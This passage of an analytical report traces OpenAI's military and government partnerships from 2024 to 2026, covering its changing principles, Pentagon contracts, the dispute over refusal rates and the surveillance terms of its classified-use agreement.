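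OpenAI kept its partnership with Anduril. The reported dissent at OpenAI was much milder than at Google in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google withdrew from it.

It is unclear whether the military ever used anything produced by the Anduril partnership. In the press release, the companies promised only to "explore" what the models could do, and no firm public evidence shows that soldiers have operated a counter-drone system with OpenAI's models in it. According to *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025), the Army chose Anduril in October 2025 as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, the part of a system that directs weapons at a target. The selection shows demand for Anduril's software but doesn't establish that OpenAI contributed to it.

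### The argument in 2025

During the next five months, OpenAI used the same argument to ask for things other than military work, including lighter regulation and more data centers. In its January Economic Blueprint, OpenAI (2025) compared AI to the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag and set a speed limit of four miles an hour. The United States took a friendlier approach and gained an industry whose national security benefits became clear as the First World War approached.

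The risk in this story is that regulation lets another country get ahead. The history is rather selective, since Parliament lifted those restrictions for light vehicles in 1896, more than a decade before Ford's Model T. The comparison also leaves out the people cars killed and the federal safety standards that Congress eventually required.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the US AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. It asked for faster adoption of AI by federal agencies and relief from state AI laws, and it warned that China was catching up, citing the developer DeepSeek as its main example. OpenAI focused on the danger of the US losing its lead in AI and wrote much less about how the US government might misuse that lead.

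Two months later, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help other governments build AI infrastructure. In the program's security paper, OpenAI commits to three principles: extending its technology leadership, building an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. None of these limits what a government may do with AI. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that "democracies" should lead, but the May 2025 paper gives that opportunity to "OpenAI and the United States".

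### The principles of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI replaced its one-page statement of values with five pages of principles for national security and law enforcement. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process, and OpenAI held listening sessions with employees, according to the company's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI was much franker about the first premise in the new principles, writing, "Putting powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power." It also acknowledged that people may defer to a system's output or lack the time to check it.

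In the principles, OpenAI also abandons the justification its leaders had given for the Anduril partnership. They do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or targeting. OpenAI now rejects "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" because the same capability can count as either, depending on its purpose and context. In December 2024, some employees had correctly doubted that the company could maintain that distinction.

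In its place, OpenAI requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. Baker has attributed the phrase to the Pentagon. People must make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including what type of target the system may engage, for how long and over what area, but they do not have to approve each shot. Systems that automate much of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

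Suppose a base commander turns on a counter-drone system for one night, limits it to small drones within three kilometers and lets it fire without human approval of each shot. The 2024 text, read plainly, forbids this because the system destroys property. The 2026 principles could permit it because a person has set the target type, duration and area. The same rule would apply if the commander added helicopters to the list, but the decision should get more scrutiny because people may die. OpenAI considers the principles consistent with its February 2026 agreement with the Defense Department. However, the agreement sounds stricter because, according to OpenAI's summary, it bars using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

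The table compares the main commitments of October 2024 with their later versions.

| October 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams lead a formal review of each use | A "set process", in which past decisions serve as precedents | Kept, but OpenAI no longer names the teams |
| No use to harm people or destroy property | Force allowed with appropriate human judgment | Loosened |
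| Protect individual rights | No mass domestic surveillance; no automated decisions on arrest or detention | More precise, but the surveillance limit covers only people within a government's jurisdiction |
| Work with countries that share democratic values | Some partners "may not fit neatly"; strategic alignment may count | Loosened |
| Government uses subject to oversight | No powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee their use | More precise |
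| Help set norms "with transparency and care" | Principles public; precedents shared inside the company | Partly kept |

OpenAI's usage policies still ban weapons, but the company can now grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions. The precedents it sets, which it calls "case law", will therefore matter more than its principles, much as court decisions matter more than a vaguely worded law. Courts publish their decisions, but OpenAI has promised to share its own only with employees, subject to legal and security obligations.

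In August 2026, OpenAI offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also plans to test tools that let reviewers trace how AI affected a government decision. The oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, which only authorized officials will see.

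## OpenAI for Government and the Defense Department agreement of June 2025

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, a program that brought its public-sector work under one name. The program's first partnership was an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

Much of the launch relabeled existing work. The program took in OpenAI's projects with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury, along with ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for government agencies (OpenAI, 2025). Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* noted that the company called the program an "initiative" and had not set up a formal business unit. But OpenAI also offered agencies hands-on support, advance information about new technology and, "on a limited basis", custom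 models for national security. It did not explain how a custom model would differ from the public one. Such a model might handle military subjects better, or it might refuse fewer requests, and the second possibility led to a dispute in 2026.

OpenAI cited a pilot in Pennsylvania as evidence that its tools helped public servants. State employees in the pilot found that ChatGPT cut the time they spent on routine tasks by about 105 minutes a day. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many employees took part or how the savings were measured. If the employees estimated their own savings, the figure is much weaker evidence than one from timing similar groups with and without ChatGPT. Time saved on routine tasks is also a poor guide to how well a model would analyze intelligence.

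Low prices helped ChatGPT spread through the civilian government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, secured ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency, according to GSA (2025). OpenAI reported in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense for federal, state, local, and tribal governments* (2026) that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026. A new agreement, which runs from October 2026 through December 2028, waives the monthly license fee of $15 per user, halves usage charges, and also covers state, local and tribal governments. Agencies still pay for usage, so OpenAI earns more as they come to rely on its models.

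### The money

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, as a prototype other transaction agreement, a kind of federal agreement that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the agreement had a value of $200,000,000, which is the most the department may pay, and the work would finish in July 2026. At signing, the department obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, about 1% of that maximum.

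The later record suggests that the agreement resembles big technology contracts with huge advertised totals and small guarantees, though Breaking Defense thought its one-year schedule set it apart from them. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the procurement data site's page on the agreement, was last modified on March 31, 2026. By then the end date had moved to June 15, 2027, and total obligations were still about $2.0 million. The potential value of the award, which HigherGov lists separately from the department's $200 million figure, had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

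These numbers are hard to check against official data. Poulson explains that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, and that the main procurement database now requires a login. The department may have committed more since March, or it may pay for OpenAI's models through other contracts. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), agreed to sell OpenAI's products to government customers for classified and unclassified work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*. Money OpenAI received through those sales would not appear under the June 2025 agreement.

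The agreement committed less money than OpenAI's little-noticed training contract with U.S. Cyber Command. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that the command obligated the full $3.5 million in October 2025. Even the agreement's $200 million ceiling was only about 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time of the agreement. The agreement probably mattered more to the company as a way into the department than as income.

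HigherGov classifies the award as competed but lists the number of bidders as "Not Applicable", so it is unclear how many companies, if any, OpenAI beat.

### Two descriptions of the same work

The Defense Department announced that OpenAI would build prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means back-office work. OpenAI wrote that the agreement would help transform the department's "administrative operations" and did not mention warfighting. Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". All uses had to follow OpenAI's usage policies. An OpenAI official reminded Breaking Defense that these policies prohibited developing or using weapons.

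The two announcements do not strictly contradict each other, since defending a military network is arguably part of warfighting. A CDAO official also described the work to Breaking Defense in rather mundane terms, as prototyping "agentic workflows", in which semi-autonomous programs complete tasks that people used to do. But the contract papers fit the department's description better. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of them through a lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). According to the papers, the prototypes were to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the department hoped to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

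The department's agreements with three other companies use the same wording, so it does not show that OpenAI worked on autonomous systems. But OpenAI's announcement looks selective, because someone who read only that would have expected help with medical appointments and purchasing records.

According to the papers, the department could also give OpenAI test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. OpenAI would comment on the department's AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of upcoming models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released text supports her claim of close collaboration, but the government redacted much of what would confirm or refute that the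 work involved such systems.

Two weeks before the launch, at a Washington conference on June 2, Mulligan justified such closeness by saying that partnering with the government was part of developing AI "safely and responsibly", according to The Washington Times (2025). She is right about some risks. The government has secret knowledge of nuclear weapons and foreign hackers, and without it a company may be unable to tell how much its model helps an attacker. This is a reason to test models together, but it doesn't follow that the company should also supply the government with models for warfighting. A company that depends on an agency's business may also find it harder to be frank with that agency about a product's faults.

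Khlaaf, who was chief scientist at the AI Now Institute by 2026, similarly objected to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that independent assessors would serve the public better. The department could commission risk forecasts from both companies and independent assessors, since developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not.

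On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award seems to be its June agreement, because a CDAO official had said in June that partnerships with other companies would follow within weeks. The extra suppliers weakened OpenAI's bargaining position, because the Defense Department could ask one of the other three if OpenAI refused to allow a particular use.

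### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

Within seven months, OpenAI had to decide whether to accept the department's terms for much wider use. On February 9, 2026, it announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its 3 million military and civilian staff (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). This version was for unclassified work such as summarizing policy documents, drafting contracts and preparing compliance checklists, and would support "all lawful uses".

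Semafor reported that OpenAI had spent months considering whether employees would accept the deployment. Some employees favored it because they did not want to give xAI's chatbot, Grok, an advantage. OpenAI accepted the department's terms but kept the public ChatGPT's standard guardrails, while Google and xAI removed some of theirs. ChatGPT might therefore refuse a soldier's request even though the contract allowed any lawful request.

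OpenAI and the department had aimed to launch in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but the product, now called ChatGPT Mil, did not go live until August 31, after months of security testing (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). GenAI.mil already had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that Google's Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT was better for working with text.

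### The dispute over refusals

Guardrails became a more difficult issue on the department's classified networks. A version of the contract numbered P00003, which would have expanded the June 2025 agreement, called for "minimal refusal rates" from "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security.

OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was an early draft and that the department had removed the phrase at the company's request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not final. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of P00003 on February 6, 2026.

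The department could easily have released a draft by mistake, and OpenAI's denial is specific. Neither side has published the signed text, which would settle the matter. The next version, dated February 27, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government has blacked out everything beneath it.

### The classified-use agreement of February 2026

The February 27 version amended the June 2025 agreement to allow the department to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI signed it on the day Anthropic's negotiations collapsed over its refusal to permit classified use without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had introduced the original agreement eight months earlier with examples from health care and purchasing.

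OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI also announced three red lines, which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

The published contract's restriction on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, and department policy requires only appropriate human judgment. Similarly, the clause on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already require a human's approval.

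OpenAI relies on technical limits to close this gap. The models run only in the cloud, and the company argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself. Cloud-only deployment makes some uses harder, such as steering a drone that has lost its data link, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send the coordinates to drones that run other software.

OpenAI also runs its own safety systems, including classifiers, programs that detect prohibited requests and answers. A classifier can catch a request to pick targets, but it is likely to miss a harmless-looking translation that someone later uses to pick targets.

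The other safeguard is staff with security clearances. OpenAI said that its engineers would help the government and that its safety researchers would stay "in the loop". Contract papers obtained by The Intercept allow OpenAI to send the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. They may notice misuse there, but their job is to help soldiers use the system more effectively. A section headed "System Oversight" might explain who can stop a use and how, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released on Google and xAI.

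OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, described the terms as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". Both could be right, because OpenAI was comparing its terms with Anthropic's original contract, while Lewin was comparing them with the department's last offer to Anthropic.

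### Surveillance and the wording of March 2

Critics objected most to the surveillance terms. The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. Jain's point about data brokers applied to this wording because a contract that permits all lawful purposes might let the department use OpenAI's models to analyze data it buys.

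Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued that the agreement did allow domestic surveillance. He cited Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities listed in the contract, under which agencies collect communications abroad and incidentally pick up some Americans' messages.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, reported a partial answer from Mulligan. She had told OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most intelligence gathering and covert action. Military operations generally come under Title 10. Legal scholars replied that the two titles overlap in practice and that the Defense Intelligence Agency works under both. Jain thought excluding Title 50 would reduce the risk without removing it.

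On March 2, OpenAI and the department added language prohibiting intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This is a better answer than Mulligan's because it excludes whole agencies, whichever part of the law they work under. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reported that Brown acknowledged the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered".

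Suppose a military analyst buys phone-location records and asks the model to trace one American's movements for a month. The February text might have allowed this, depending on what "unconstrained" means, but the March text forbids it. If the analyst is instead studying a foreign port and the records happen to include American visitors, the March text probably allows the work, because nobody set out to track the Americans. It is less clear what the analyst may then do with the Americans' records.

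Jain also warned that the government could change the laws and policies that the limits depend on. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to them "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its terms. The excerpts only partly support this. They cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests a fixed version. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law", which would normally mean the law in force when someone uses the system.

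OpenAI said it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. To do so, it would first have to detect the breach on a classified network and then be willing to lose an important customer.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the agreement, arguing that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Altman himself called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI argued that the military needed strong models and that an agreement might ease tensions between the government and AI companies. It had asked the department to offer every company the same terms. The surveillance clause had to be rewritten within three days, which supports Kalinowski's complaint about haste.

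### Changes since March 2026

According to DW, the department signed agreements for its classified networks on May 1, 2026, with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* lists Oracle as an eighth. The department described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and left Anthropic out. OpenAI had wanted its terms to be available to all its competitors, and The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same ones. Having more suppliers makes it easier for the department to replace any company that enforces its limits strictly.

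OpenAI still stands by the three red lines, and its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept in September 2026 that the signed agreement included them all. The company has also begun to supply allied militaries. In November 2026 it gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).
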